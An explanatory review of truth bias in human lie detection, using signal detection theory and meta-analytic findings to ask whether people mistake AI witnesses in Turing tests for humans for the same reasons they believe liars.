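# Truth bias in lie detection and the judging of AI conversations as human

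## Two judgements: honest or lying, human or AI

Truth bias is the tendency to judge statements honest more often than dishonest, whether or not they are. Psychologists have studied it for decades by showing volunteers a mixture of truths and lies and counting how many they judge honest. In newer experiments, people read a typed conversation and judge whether one of the speakers is a person or an AI system, and they often mistake the AI for a person. This may be the same habit that makes people believe liars, or a different mistake that resembles it.

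Whether more suspicion would help depends on why readers mistake AIs for people. Some readers may notice the signs of an AI and still give every speaker the benefit of the doubt, and they would do better if they were more suspicious. Suspicion would not help readers who cannot tell AIs from people, because they would catch more AIs but also mistake more people for AIs.

### The lie-detection experiment

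In a lie-detection experiment, senders make statements that the experimenter knows to be true or false, and judges mark each one "truth" or "lie". In *Deceptively simple* (Wright, Berry and Bird, 2013), 51 volunteers sat in small circles, mostly of five, and filled in a survey of ten opinions, such as whether to ban smoking in all public places. On each turn, one volunteer picked up a card with a topic and an instruction to lie or tell the truth, then defended a real or pretended opinion for about 20 seconds. The others marked their verdicts, which the experimenters checked against the survey answers. The most credible sender and the most accurate judge each stood to win £50.

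In Wright and colleagues' study, half of each sender's statements were true. The share of statements that are lies is called the base rate, and one half is customary in the field, according to Zloteanu and Vuorre (2024) in *A Tutorial for Deception Detection Analysis*. Wright and colleagues did not tell participants the ratio, in case they tried to balance their answers to match it.

This much contact between sender and judge is rare. Levine, in *Deception Detection Accuracy*, lists face-to-face, video, audio-only and written versions of the experiment. But Wright and colleagues point out that only 9 percent of the studies in Bond and DePaulo's *Accuracy of deception judgments* (2006), the review that put average accuracy at 54 percent, had any real interaction between sender and judge. Judges usually watch or listen to a recording, or read a text, and cannot ask the sender anything.

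Critics object that volunteers who lie on instruction are only following orders, and that laboratory studies therefore lack the essence of deception. Wright and colleagues reply that people often have to lie in daily life too, because of their jobs or family roles. The objection matters less for a comparison with AI, because an AI system in a Turing test also follows instructions that an experimenter wrote.

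### The Turing test and its variants

In the game that Alan Turing proposed in 1950, an interrogator exchanges typed messages with two hidden witnesses, a human and a machine, and then says which is which. The machine passes if the interrogator cannot reliably tell them apart. Later experimenters have often simplified the game. *Assessing LLMs in Art Contexts* (2025) notes that some of them show the judge a single response and ask whether a human or an AI wrote it. A judge who meets one witness at a time can call every witness human, which is impossible in Turing's version because the judge knows that one of the two is a machine and has to pick. Psychologists call the paired design a forced choice.

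Experiments also differ in what the judge may do. An interactive judge questions the witness and can follow up on a suspicious answer. *GPT-4 is judged more human than humans* (Rathi, Taylor and colleagues, 2024) introduced the displaced judge, who only reads the transcript of someone else's interrogation. This judge is limited to the interrogator's questions and cannot see how long the witness took to reply. Rathi and colleagues justify the design by arguing that more people read an online exchange than take part in it. It is also closer to the usual lie-detection experiment, in which judges are given a recording and cannot question the speaker.

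In *Naive psychology and the inverted Turing test* (1996), the cognitive scientist Stuart Watt proposed a Turing test with a machine as the judge. Watt argued that the ordinary test relies on a natural faculty for understanding other minds, and that this faculty biases the interrogator. People ascribe mental states to almost anything, sometimes with little regard to how it behaves. Watt therefore gave the machine the task of judging, so that the experimenter could study how it ascribes mental states.

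Under the pass rule, which Watt (1998) also gives in *Seeing things as people*, the machine must be unable to tell two humans apart, or to tell a human from a machine of its own class, yet it must succeed wherever a human observer would. Watt wanted the machine to match human judgement, mistakes included, so a flawless AI detector would not pass. One difficulty Watt foresaw is that a machine judging a system identical to itself can draw on private knowledge, much as a person could when asking an identical twin about eye colour. This difficulty is now a practical one because the same language model can both write a witness's lines and judge them.

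Researchers today mostly use the inverted test simply to measure detection. Rathi and colleagues gave language models the same transcripts as their human readers, so the models were also displaced judges. *Human or Machine?* (2026) extends the idea to speech by having nine models judge spoken dialogues.

In all of these experiments, the judges knew they might encounter a lie or an AI. Rathi and colleagues told their readers that some witnesses would be human and others AI, and volunteers in lie-detection studies could see a "Lie" box on the answer form. Someone scrolling through a forum may never consider whether a post is honest or its author is human. The verdicts therefore show how people judge when prompted to consider the question, and they could well understate how much people accept without that prompt.

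### What percent correct hides

According to Zloteanu and Vuorre, lie-detection judges are usually scored by the percentage of their verdicts that are correct. This percentage depends both on how well a judge can tell lies from honest statements and on how readily the judge gives one answer rather than the other. Signal detection theory, which psychologists first applied to perception, separates the two. Stanislaw and Todorov (1999), in *Calculation of signal detection theory measures*, call this separation the theory's major contribution to psychology.

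The theory assumes that each case gives the judge an impression that varies in strength, such as how human a witness seems. If the judge has any skill, human witnesses will seem more human on average than AI witnesses, but impressions vary, so the two groups form overlapping bell curves. The judge sets a threshold and answers "human" for every witness who seems more human than that. The theory treats judgements of honesty the same way.

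Two rates describe the judge's answers when "honest" or "human" is treated as the signal. The hit rate H is the share of honest statements that the judge calls honest, or of human witnesses that the judge calls human. The false-alarm rate F is the share of lies that the judge calls honest, or of AI witnesses that the judge calls human. In a Turing test, H is the pass rate of the human witnesses and F is the pass rate of the AI witnesses.

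Both measures use a function, z, that turns a proportion into a position on a standard bell curve. It gives the point, counted in standard deviations from the middle, that has that proportion of the curve to its left. So z(0.50) is 0, z(0.84) is about 1 and z(0.16) is about −1. The function stretches the extremes: a rise from 50 to 60 percent adds only 0.25 to z, while a rise from 89 to 99 percent adds 1.1. The two measures are

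d' = z(H) − z(F)

c = −(z(H) + z(F)) / 2

Sensitivity, d', is the distance between the peaks of the two curves in standard deviations. A value of zero means that the judge cannot tell the classes apart, and a negative value means that the judge has them the wrong way round. Stanislaw and Todorov attribute negative values to sampling error or to people mixing up the two answers, but a judge who relied on a misleading sign of humanness would also produce them. The criterion, c, is the distance of the threshold from the point where the curves cross. A negative c means that the judge needs little evidence to answer "honest" or "human", and so leans towards that answer.

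The percentage can leave out a lot, as an invented example shows. Ana and Boris each judge 200 witnesses one at a time, 100 of them human and 100 AI.

| | Ana | Boris |
|---|---|---|
| Human witnesses called human | 60 | 95 |
| AI witnesses called human | 40 | 75 |
| Percent correct | 60 | 60 |
| d' | 0.51 | 0.97 |
| c | 0.00 | −1.16 |

Ana and Boris each give 120 correct verdicts. Ana is not very skilled, but she has no bias toward either answer. Boris tells people from machines almost twice as well, as measured by d', but he loses that advantage by answering "human" 170 times out of 200. With a neutral threshold he would get about 69 percent right. An experimenter who looked only at the AI witnesses would think Boris was the worse judge, because he calls 75 of them human and Ana calls 40 of them human.

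A forced choice would show the difference. Stanislaw and Todorov explain that a judge who compares two cases with each other needs no threshold, so the percentage correct measures sensitivity alone, provided the judge does not favour one position, such as the left-hand witness. Their conversion formula predicts 64 percent correct for Ana and 75 percent for Boris. However, Turing's two-witness design is a forced choice and cannot show a lean towards "human", so only experiments with one witness at a time can test for a counterpart of truth bias.

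The base rate, which in a Turing test is the share of witnesses that are AI, can also affect a judge's score. With the same habits, Boris would score 88 percent if 10 percent of the witnesses were AI, and 32 percent if 90 percent were. Ana would score 60 percent whatever the base rate. Wright and colleagues raise this problem in lie detection, where a judge with a truth bias looks skilled whenever most of the statements are true. Since H and F are each calculated from a single class, d' and c do not change just because the base rate does.

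Both measures have weaknesses. The formulas assume that the two bell curves are equally wide, which researchers can test with graded ratings but not with yes-or-no verdicts. A judge who calls every human witness human has a hit rate of 1, for which z is infinite, so researchers often add 0.5 to the hits and the false alarms and 1 to the number of cases in each class. An average over a few senders can also mislead because, as Zloteanu and Vuorre warn, some people seem honest whatever they say. The same is presumably true of AI witnesses, where one well-written character could account for the whole result.

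The sign of c depends on which verdict a study counts as the signal. *Can lies be detected unconsciously?* uses "truthful", so truth bias gives a negative c. *The effect of statement type and repetition on deception detection* uses "deceptive", so truth bias gives a positive c. Wright and colleagues also use "lie" as the signal but describe a negative value as truth bias. This contradicts their own formula, in which a negative value means many "lie" verdicts.

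Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026) raise a deeper problem with c in *Sensitivity or Criterion?*, which applies the same two formulas to language models that must decide whether to act. They caution that a criterion calculated from right-or-wrong labels depends on the particular mix of examples and has no zero point that different tests share. In a Turing test, c can therefore change when the chatbot does, even if the reader's threshold stays the same. Suppose that people average 2 on a reader's private scale of humanness and an old chatbot averages 0, each with a standard deviation of 1, and that the reader's threshold is 1. Then c is zero. If a better chatbot averages 1.5 and the reader keeps the same threshold, the reader still accepts 84 percent of the people, but the false-alarm rate rises from 16 to 69 percent, d' falls from 2 to 0.5, and c drops to −0.75. That value indicates a strong lean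 towards "human", although the reader has not become any more trusting.

### A strong claim and a weak one

The remark that people believe chatbots the way they believe liars can mean two things. The stronger claim is that truth bias causes people to accept AI witnesses as human. On this view, people take a machine for a person for the same reason they believe a liar, which is a general readiness to believe. If so, the people who most often judge lies to be honest, relative to their skill at detecting lies, should also be the most inclined to answer "human", and whatever makes someone warier of liars should also make them warier of disguised machines.

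The weak claim is only that the two judgements show a similar lean, with c below zero in both, whatever the cause. It could easily be true while the strong claim is false. This would happen if judges of AI had an out-of-date threshold, like the reader above, or if they tended to see minds in things, the tendency that interested Watt, which has no obvious connection with believing what people say. Rathi and colleagues' transcripts allow a partial check on that tendency because they include ELIZA, a simple chatbot from 1966. If judges recognise ELIZA as a program but mistake the newer systems for people, they are not just seeing people everywhere. But a judge with a very low threshold would still reject a program crude enough to fall below it, so recognising ELIZA does not rule out a lean.

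*Eroding the Truth-Default* (2026) applies truth-default theory to AI-written text. The theory holds that people believe by default and start to doubt only when something prompts them, and the paper suggests that fluent AI output may be weakening that default. Its concern there is with users who assume that the output is accurate. Whether a person wrote the text is a separate question, since a reader can doubt everything a message says and still assume that a person wrote it.

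Both claims could also be wrong. If judges accept AI witnesses and people as human about half the time each, with c near zero, then they cannot tell the two apart and have no bias toward answering "human" for truth bias to explain.

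## How well people detect lies, and how far they lean towards belief

People do lean towards belief when they try to detect lies, but less than the name "truth bias" suggests, and their lack of skill is a bigger problem. *Accuracy of deception judgments*, a 2006 review by the psychologists Charles Bond and Bella DePaulo, pooled results from 206 documents and 24,483 judges and found an average accuracy of 54 percent. The judges recognised 61 percent of the truths but only 47 percent of the lies.

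### What went into the average

Bond and DePaulo looked for every English-language report available by September 2005 that measured how accurately people tell lies from truths. They found 133 published documents and 73 unpublished ones, the earliest from 1941. They wanted to measure ordinary, unaided judgement of strangers, so they left out studies in which judges knew the person they were judging, received training or had a polygraph record. They also left out studies that contained only lies or only truths, because a judge could score 100 percent in those by giving the same answer every time.

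In a typical study, 41 judges each assessed 16 messages from 16 senders, and a message lasted 52 seconds. Most judges were college students who watched a recording with sound.

The review counts each independent group of judges as one sample, and 292 of its 384 samples have a percentage of correct verdicts. An unweighted average counts a group of 20 judges as much as a group of 800. A weighted average gives more influence to samples with more precise results, usually those with more judgements. Accuracy is similar either way, at 53.98 percent unweighted and 53.46 percent weighted. The share of "honest" verdicts differs slightly more, at 56.86 percent unweighted and 55.23 percent weighted. The figures of 61 and 47 percent are unweighted and come from the 207 samples with separate rates for truths and lies.

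Journals do not seem to have made truth bias look larger than it is by favouring studies that found it. Judges called 57 percent of messages honest in the unpublished studies and 54 percent in the published ones.

Accuracy varies little from study to study. The worst sample averaged 31 percent and the best 73 percent, but the middle half fell between 50 and 58 percent, and chance differences between groups of judges account for almost half of the variance. Once Bond and DePaulo removed that part, the standard deviation between studies was 4.5 percentage points for accuracy and 8.1 points for the share of "honest" verdicts. Where judges caught more lies, they tended to disbelieve more truths, with a correlation of −0.53 between accuracy on lies and accuracy on truths. One would expect this pattern if the studies differed mainly in how suspicious their judges were.

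### Little skill and a modest lean

With "honest" as the signal, the hit rate is 0.61. The false-alarm rate is 0.53, because judges who catch 47 percent of lies believe the other 53 percent. The formulas then give

d' = 0.28 − 0.08 = 0.20

c = −(0.28 + 0.08) / 2 = −0.18

This figure is calculated from pooled results, which mix studies with different thresholds, so it only approximates the typical judge. Bond and DePaulo calculated d' separately for each of the 207 samples and found a mean of 0.24 and a median of 0.22, which are close to the pooled figure. By either estimate, the typical judge of lies has less than half the sensitivity of Ana, the unskilled but unbiased judge in the invented example, and only a small fraction of Boris's lean.

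Unlike Boris, the typical judge of lies would gain almost nothing from a neutral threshold. With a d' of 0.24, the best possible score on an even mixture of lies and truths is 54.79 percent, and the judges in these samples scored 54.45 percent. Truth bias therefore explains hardly any of their poor accuracy in the laboratory. It mostly affects which mistakes they make, since a more suspicious judge would catch more lies but also wrongly accuse about the same number of additional honest people.

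The same review also reports a standardised difference of about 0.40 between judges' responses to truths and to lies, which is larger than roughly 60 percent of the effects that social psychologists study. This statistic, which is not the same as d', makes judges look more skilled because Bond and DePaulo divided by the spread between judges, who resemble one another closely. The difference can be large on this scale even if every judge is wrong about nearly half of the messages.

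Bond and DePaulo point out that senders contribute to the lean towards belief as well as judges, because all senders, including the liars, are trying to seem honest. If they succeed, c will be negative even for a judge with no special readiness to believe, as with the reader who met a better chatbot. Bond and DePaulo leave open how much of the lean comes from senders and how much from judges.

The lean towards belief also depends on the medium. Judges called 52 percent of messages honest when they watched silent video, 56 percent with picture and sound, and 59 percent with sound alone. They were also least accurate with silent video, scoring barely above 50 percent.

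Transcripts are the most relevant format for a comparison with Turing tests, because a displaced judge also works from text. In experiments that compared the formats directly, people were about as accurate with a transcript as with a recording they could hear. They believed transcripts less often than recordings with picture and sound, although only five comparisons support this. The average lean towards belief in lie-detection studies comes mostly from people who watched and listened, so it may overstate the lean of people who read.

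### Differences between judges and between senders

In *Individual Differences in Judging Deception* (2008), Bond and DePaulo examined 247 samples to find out whether some people detect lies better than others. Raw scores alone cannot show this, because some judges will do well by luck. If 100 people flipped coins to judge 16 messages, about four would get at least 12 right. After correcting for luck, Bond and DePaulo found only tiny differences in ability. Judges differed more in how readily they called statements honest.

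This second difference lets researchers test the strong claim's prediction that the most credulous judges of lies will also answer "human" most often. The test can largely ignore differences in skill at catching lies, because people have little of that skill and so vary little in it.

Professional experience does not seem to help either. The 2006 review included 2,842 people whose jobs might have taught them to spot lies, including police officers, judges, psychiatrists and auditors. In the 20 comparisons where experts and other people judged the same messages, Bond and DePaulo found no advantage for the experts. Across the whole literature, experts called 52 percent of messages honest and other judges 56 percent, which might suggest that experience makes people more suspicious but no better at distinguishing lies from truths. However, the gap was smaller in the direct comparisons and could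 have been due to chance.

Senders differ much more than judges do. In the 2008 analysis, the verdict depended more on how credible the sender seemed than on anything about the judge, and some people seemed credible whether or not they were lying. Levine, a communication researcher, has attributed the average accuracy of 54 percent to "a few transparent liars". Suppose that judges always catch one liar in six and guess about everyone else. They would then judge half of the truths and 58 percent of the lies correctly, for an average of 54 percent.

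That example leaves out truth bias, but it shows that the average need not reflect a slight ability to detect every lie. Judges could instead be unable to detect most liars and almost certain about a few. We can't tell these possibilities apart from a single d', because the formula assumes that lies form one bell curve.

### Weak cues, mostly the right ones

A judge who cannot check the facts has to rely on cues, features of a person's words or behaviour that might differ between lies and truths. DePaulo and colleagues collected 1,338 estimates of 158 such cues in *Cues to deception* (2003). Liars were somewhat less forthcoming than truth tellers, told less compelling stories with fewer ordinary imperfections, and seemed more tense. But many behaviours were only weakly linked to lying, or had no detectable link.

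People may detect lies poorly because they look for the wrong cues, or because the right cues carry too little information. Surveys support the first explanation. In a study of 58 countries, the most common belief about liars in 51 of them was that they avoid eye contact, which is not a valid sign of lying. However, people may not know what their own verdicts depend on.

In *Why Do Lie-Catchers Fail?*, Hartwig and Bond (2011) collected studies of 66 cues and correlated each cue with whether judges thought the sender was lying. Eye contact had little influence (−0.15). Judges responded much more to senders who seemed incompetent (0.59) or ambivalent (0.49). They were also right to distrust accounts that lacked detail, since the number of details correlated negatively with both being thought a liar (−0.37) and actually lying (−0.20).

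To weigh the two explanations against each other, Hartwig and Bond used the lens model, which the psychologist Egon Brunswik developed for judgements that rest on uncertain evidence. It breaks a judge's accuracy into three parts:

accuracy = predictability of lies × predictability of verdicts × match

The predictability of lies is how well a statistical formula can tell from the cues whether the sender is lying. The predictability of verdicts is how well a formula can tell from the cues what the judge will answer, and it is low if the judge uses them erratically. The match is the correlation between the predictions of the two formulas, and it is high if the judge gives most weight to the cues that deserve it. Each quantity is a correlation, with 1 as the maximum. Hartwig and Bond's estimates were

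0.21 = 0.36 × 0.63 × 0.93

Judges' use of cues already matches the cues' actual links to lying so closely that a perfect match would raise accuracy only from 0.21 to 0.23. The weakness of the cues limits accuracy far more. In 249 studies of other kinds of judgement, cues predicted the thing being judged with an average correlation of 0.80. If lies were that predictable, the same judges would reach an accuracy of 0.47 without improving.

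The 0.93 figure is less secure than the others because Hartwig and Bond inferred the match from the other three numbers instead of measuring it directly. They assumed that what the cues don't explain about the lies is unrelated to what they don't explain about the verdicts. If the two are slightly related, as they are in other fields, the match falls to between 0.73 and 0.86. Judges would then have more room to improve, but even if the match rose from 0.73 to perfect, accuracy would reach only about 0.27.

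Evidence that does not depend on this assumption supports the same conclusion. Hartwig and Bond found that, across 57 cues, those more strongly linked to lying also tended to be more strongly linked to being thought a liar, with a correlation of 0.59. The correlation rose to 0.72 when they used only studies that had measured both links for the same senders.

The judges' main mistake was reading too much into the cues. On average, a cue was almost three times as strongly related to the verdicts as to actual lying. Once Hartwig and Bond allowed for this exaggeration, only one cue, arm movements, still differed significantly in how strongly it was related to verdicts and to lying. They found no cues that judges took as signs of lying but that were more common in truths, or vice versa. Teaching people the correct cues would therefore do little good. Hartwig and Bond recommend finding ways to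 make liars and truth tellers behave more differently.

Some cues are stronger than the 2003 review suggested. According to *The relationship between complications, common knowledge details and self-handicapping strategies and veracity* (Vrij, Palena and colleagues, 2021), the total number of details is the best of the frequently studied verbal cues. Truth tellers give more details than liars, by 0.55 standard deviations. A judge who counted details perfectly and set a neutral threshold would still be right only about 61 percent of the time on that cue alone.

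Practitioners often tell Vrij and colleagues that they cannot use the amount of detail as a cue, because someone who hears a single statement does not know how much detail that speaker normally gives. Some familiarity with the speaker helps. In experiments that tested this directly, Bond and DePaulo found that judges who had encountered the speaker beforehand averaged 56 percent accuracy, compared with 52 percent for those who had not.

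### The veracity effect and the Park-Levine model

Because judges lean towards "honest", they are right about truths more often than about lies. Deception researchers call this the veracity effect, and Levine treats it as a consequence of truth bias. The Park-Levine model expresses the resulting dependence on the base rate as a weighted average:

accuracy = (share of truths × accuracy on truths) + (share of lies × accuracy on lies)

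By Bond and DePaulo's rates, a typical judge correctly classifies 61 percent of true statements and 47 percent of lies. If 75 percent of the statements are true, that judge gets 0.75 × 61 + 0.25 × 47 = 57.5 percent right. The table compares this judge with someone who pays no attention and calls every statement honest.

| Share of statements that are true | Typical judge: percent correct | Always "honest": percent correct | Typical judge: percent of "lie" verdicts that are right |
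|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 54.0 | 50 | 55 |
| 75% | 57.5 | 75 | 29 |
| 90% | 59.6 | 90 | 12 |

The typical judge's accuracy rises linearly with the share of statements that are true, from 47 percent if everyone lies to 61 percent if nobody does, without any change in skill. As that share grows, an inattentive judge who believes every statement soon does much better. When 90 percent of statements are true, the typical judge wrongly doubts so many honest people that only about one accusation in eight is correct. A judge with a modest truth bias can therefore still be far too suspicious when lies are rare.

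The model assumes that accuracy on truths and accuracy on lies stay the same when the proportion of lies changes. This is plausible in a laboratory where nobody tells the judges that proportion. Levine and colleagues reported that accuracy was "a predictable linear function" of the share of truths, and they later ran base-rate experiments with live conversations and with participants in Korea. Bond and DePaulo doubt that the assumption holds outside the laboratory. People have some idea of where lying is common and can become more suspicious there. Liars have some idea of this too, and should lie where others are most trusting if they can choose.

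The usual figure of 54 percent therefore depends a good deal on the convention of making half of the messages lies, which 343 of the 384 samples in the 2006 review followed exactly. *A Fresh View of the Veracity Effect in Deception Research* (*Communication Research*, 2025) reanalyses Bond and DePaulo's data from the standpoint of truth-default theory, concentrating on truth bias, the veracity effect and the consequences of these even mixtures. The separate accuracy rates for truths and lies are more useful than the 54 percent, because a reader can combine them to calculate overall accuracy for any mixture, provided that the mixture does not change how people judge the messages.

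Levine measures truth bias as the share of all messages that judges call honest, and reports always finding a share above one half. An even mixture of truths and lies has the advantage of making this measure easy to interpret. If 90 percent of the messages were true, a flawless judge would call 90 percent of them honest and would appear to have a very large truth bias.

### Would people do better outside the laboratory?

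Critics have long suspected that laboratory lies are hard to detect because the liars have little at stake, as when a volunteer lies about a film. In 20 experiments that varied senders' motivation to be believed, Bond and DePaulo found that judges could tell lies from truths slightly better when the senders were motivated. Comparisons between studies showed no such benefit, with accuracy close to 54 percent whether or not senders had an incentive. Motivation had a clearer effect on belief, with judges calling 57 percent of messages honest when senders had no special motivation and 53 percent when they did. People who are anxious to be believed apparently look less honest even when they are telling the truth.

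Researchers have also studied lies with serious consequences, including lies told by murderers and by suspects under interrogation. Bond and DePaulo report that accuracy in these studies stays within a few points of 50 percent. They attribute the occasional result of 70 percent or more to luck, because such results tend to come from only a few messages or from a selected group of judges.

Another possibility is that the judges do not try hard enough, since only about 12 percent of the samples in the 2006 review gave them a special incentive. *Why Don't People Lie More?* reports an experiment that offered incentives to both speakers and judges. Students at the University of California, San Diego, each recorded a true and a false account of a news event, and online participants judged the 200 videos. The judges were still not much better than chance. The students had expected viewers to believe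 67 percent of the true videos and 51 percent of the false ones, so they too overestimated how well people can tell the difference.

The objection that senders lie on instruction is harder to dismiss. Outside the laboratory, some people lie far more than others, and a judge may know or guess who they are. Bond and DePaulo accept that experimenters remove this information when they make everyone lie, including people who would normally avoid it. Some later experiments let volunteers choose whether to cheat and whether to lie about it. The volunteers play a quiz for money and get a chance to cheat while the experimenter is out of the room. An interviewer then asks whether they cheated.

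The most serious objection is that judges in the standard experiment cannot check anything. When people describe how they discovered a real lie, they seldom mention the liar's behaviour at the time. According to the research that Bond and DePaulo cite, the discovery usually took days, weeks or months and involved physical evidence or a third party. The standard experiment excludes all of this and measures only how well people detect lies from behaviour and speech, so its results should not be taken as a limit on how well people can find out the truth.

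Judges do much better when they know enough about the situation to tell whether a statement fits it. In *Content in context improves deception detection accuracy* (2010), Blair, Levine and Shaw found that judges given this kind of background information were right about 75 percent of the time, compared with 57 percent for judges without it. This is consistent with Hartwig and Bond's explanation, since the judges had more informative evidence rather than more skill at reading people.

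Good questions can produce such evidence. Levine, Clare and colleagues argued in 2014 that expert lie detectors succeed by prompting people to reveal information that helps show whether they are lying, and that watching passively helps little. In their experiments, experienced interviewers questioned volunteers who had played the quiz and correctly judged whether they had cheated in more than 95 percent of cases. This could be consistent with the poor results of the experts in the 2006 review, because most of them watched recordings and could not ask questions.

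Results this good come from a narrow setting. The interviewers knew exactly what misconduct was possible and could plan their questions around it, whereas someone listening to a stranger's opinions has no such knowledge. Researchers also disagree about which methods of questioning help. Vrij and colleagues have promoted a "cognitive approach", which makes lying more mentally demanding, for instance by asking people to tell their story in reverse order. In 2018 Levine, Blair and Carpenter critically re-examined the meta-analysis that supported it.

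Students who only watched recordings of the interviews also did far better than the usual 54 percent. A displaced judge's accuracy may therefore depend heavily on what the original questioner asked.

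## Why people lean towards belief

Truth bias is a pattern in people's answers, and researchers have proposed at least five causes for it. Most concern how people come to believe what they hear, but one concerns only what they are willing to say about someone else's honesty. A reluctance to call people liars would affect only judgements about lying, whereas a general readiness to believe could affect many kinds of judgement.

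### The truth default

Levine's truth-default theory starts from how people behave when nobody has asked them about lying. Levine introduced the theory in a 2014 article, which Targow (2020), a defence lawyer in a Californian murder case, reprinted in *Appellant's Second Supplemental Brief*. Targow argued that jurors who had not heard the defence's opening statement lacked the context they needed to doubt a prosecution witness.

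According to Levine's 2014 article, listeners start by presuming that a speaker is honest, and often do not consider the possibility of a lie. An apparent motive to lie, odd behaviour, a contradiction of known facts or a warning from someone else may trigger doubt. If the trigger is strong enough, listeners stop presuming honesty and look for evidence. Levine reserves the word "suspicion" for this state of uncertainty. Listeners decide that the speaker is lying only if the evidence crosses a further threshold. Otherwise they go back to believing the speaker, without needing evidence of honesty.

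The truth default is a state of mind in which the question of deception does not arise, whereas truth bias is a tendency to judge statements true. Laboratory participants who are asked whether a statement is a lie are already considering deception, so the truth default cannot directly cause the bias measured in these experiments. Only the second part of the theory, that people return to belief when they lack enough evidence of deception, can explain it. Levine therefore expects people to believe others far more outside the laboratory than in it.

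This expectation is hard to test, because an experimenter who asks people whether they considered lying has already raised the subject. Clare (2014), in *Outcome Relevant Involvement as a Motivation for Spontaneous Veracity Judgment*, describes two experiments that avoided this problem. In the first, participants watched recorded interviews in which people talked about their lives, and wrote down whatever thoughts they had, either before or after filling in the usual form about honesty. Participants who had not yet seen the form mentioned honesty for 4 percent of the messages, compared with 24 percent for those who had. In the second experiment, participants interviewed someone face to face, and the figures were under 1 percent for those who had not seen the form and about 8 percent for those who had.

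Clare then showed 186 students a ten-minute video of a job interview. Students listed about seven relevant thoughts each. Those who listed their thoughts first and had not been told to look for lies averaged 0.42 thoughts about the applicant's honesty, so at most 42 percent of them mentioned it. An instruction to look for lies raised the average to 0.79. Clare had expected students to think more about honesty when the appointment could affect their own lives, but found no clear sign of this.

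The same students also completed a questionnaire about whether they had considered the applicant's honesty, and its results are much less favourable to the theory. Students who had not been told to look for lies averaged 5.26 on a seven-point scale, not far below the 5.96 of those who had. The lists may have missed many passing doubts, or the questionnaire may have led students to report doubts they never had. Clare's results show that people seldom volunteer thoughts about honesty, but people may still have them.

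Another objection, from Street (2015) in *ALIED*, is that Levine's list of triggers is open-ended. A supporter of the theory can therefore call anything that leads to a "lie" verdict a trigger, which makes the theory hard to refute.

The size of the lean is also hard to explain if belief is a default. Cues to lying are weak, so if judges returned to belief whenever the evidence was poor, they should believe almost everyone. Yet judges in the standard experiment judge more than 40% of messages to be lies. They may be mistaking weak cues for good evidence, which would fit Hartwig and Bond's finding that judges read too much into cues. But then the size of the lean would depend mainly on how people read cues, and the default would explain little of it.

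### How often people lie

Levine originally planned to call the theory "Truth Bias Theory" but, according to *Truth Default Theory (TDT)*, thought "bias" sounded too negative for a habit that usually leads to correct beliefs. People who presume honesty can communicate efficiently, and they will seldom be wrong as long as most of what they hear is honest.

Psychologists often quote an average of two lies per person per day. *Does information about the frequency of lying impact perceptions of honesty?* calls that figure highly misleading, because most people tell no lies on a given day and a few tell many. Serota, Levine and Boster found this pattern in a 2010 survey of 1,000 American adults. Sixty percent reported no lies in the previous 24 hours, and about 5 percent told almost half of all the lies.

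The average number of lies people tell per day can mislead. Suppose that in a group of 100 people, 60 tell no lies today, 35 tell three each and five tell 19 each. Together they tell 200 lies, an average of two each, although most of them tell none. Someone who believes everybody in this group will be right about most people all day and will do badly only with the five who lie most.

These figures are self-reported, and frequent liars may not report accurately how often they lie. The figures also give lies per day, whereas a judge needs to know what share of statements are lies. That share is probably tiny in ordinary conversation, since people say a great deal in a day. It could be much higher when a detective asks a suspect about a crime, so the survey better supports presuming honesty among friends and colleagues than in a police interview.

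The rarity of lies also does not show why people believe, because Levine and Street draw different conclusions from it about how people judge. Levine uses it to explain why a habit of automatic belief would be useful, while Street uses it to explain what people have learned from experience.

### An informed guess

According to Street's adaptive lie detector account, judges use information about the particular statement, such as a confession or the amount of detail in a story, and general knowledge about the speaker or the situation, such as the belief that salespeople often lie. They rely on information about the statement when it is informative, and otherwise guess whatever their general knowledge makes more likely. Most people have learned that others usually tell the truth, so their guesses lean towards "honest". This lean is not a default, because the same process would make them lean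 towards "lie" if they expected lies.

*Inferring Others' Hidden Thoughts* (Street, Bischof and colleagues, 2015) reports the main test. The experimenters told 80 participants about invented players who had denied cheating in a trivia game. On each trial, participants saw the name of a behaviour, such as a higher-pitched voice, decided whether the player was lying, and learned the right answer. The experimenters set the share of truthful players for each behaviour, from 20 to 80 percent. A behaviour with a share of 50 percent was useless for judging whether a player was lying.

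After this training, the experimenters told some participants that the game was easy, so most players had no need to cheat. They told the rest that it was hard, so most players must have cheated and then lied about it. Everyone then judged 80 more players without learning the answers. When the behaviour was useless as a clue, participants answered "truth" 67 percent of the time if they thought the game was easy and 41 percent if they thought it was hard. The difference shrank as the behaviours became more informative, as Street's account predicts.

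Street and colleagues also fitted a model, based on Bayes' rule, in which judges combine the two kinds of information. In terms of odds, it amounts to

odds of a "truth" verdict = odds from the behaviour × odds from the context

In the best fit, the easy game implied that 60 percent of players were honest, and the hard game implied 40 percent. When a behaviour is uninformative, its odds are 1, and the model gives "truth" verdicts 60 percent of the time in the easy game and 40 percent in the hard one. When a behaviour indicates honesty 80 percent of the time, its odds are 4, and the figures rise to 86 and 73 percent. The gap between the games falls from 20 points to 13. A different model, in which judges use either context or behaviour, whichever is more informative, and ignore the other, fitted the data about as well. The experiment shows that context matters most when behavioural cues are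 weak, but it does not establish whether people weigh the two sources together or switch between them.

The study's participants never saw or heard a speaker, and the experimenters told them what to expect. The results show that people can use such information when given it. They do not show that the usual lean towards belief comes from such information, because the study had no group without information about the game. Street and colleagues expect that such a group would have answered much like the people who thought the game was easy.

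It is also hard to tell which context people use. A volunteer in a lie-detection study could lean towards belief because most of their past conversations were honest, or not lean at all because they reason that the researchers must have included plenty of lies. Street accepts that the account does not explain how people choose between such considerations or combine them, so the complaint about Levine's open-ended triggers also applies to Street's contexts.

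Better support for the idea that judges are guessing comes from experiments that let them say they are unsure. According to Street, the lean towards belief shrinks or disappears when judges have that option. Judges who already believed the speaker should have kept answering "honest", so many of the "honest" verdicts in ordinary experiments may be guesses by judges who had to choose between "honest" and "lying".

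In *Lie–truth judgments* (2024), Levine and Street compared their rival theories and concluded that the two make many of the same predictions despite describing very different processes. The theories differ over people who expect lies. Street predicts that such people will be more accurate when more of the messages are lies, the reverse of the usual Park-Levine pattern. Under the Park-Levine model, this reversal happens whenever judges call fewer than half of the messages honest in an even mix of lies and truths. The disagreement is therefore about whether expecting lies can make people lean towards disbelief or only bring them closer to neutral.

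Levine's evidence suggests that suspicion only pushes people towards neutral. In an experiment that McCornack and Levine published in 1990, even participants whom the researchers had made suspicious still leaned towards belief, and Levine reports that none of his later studies has shown a lean towards "lie". Street and colleagues did find such a lean, with 41 percent "truth" verdicts, but their participants were judging labels on a screen. People may find it harder to assume that an actual speaker is lying.

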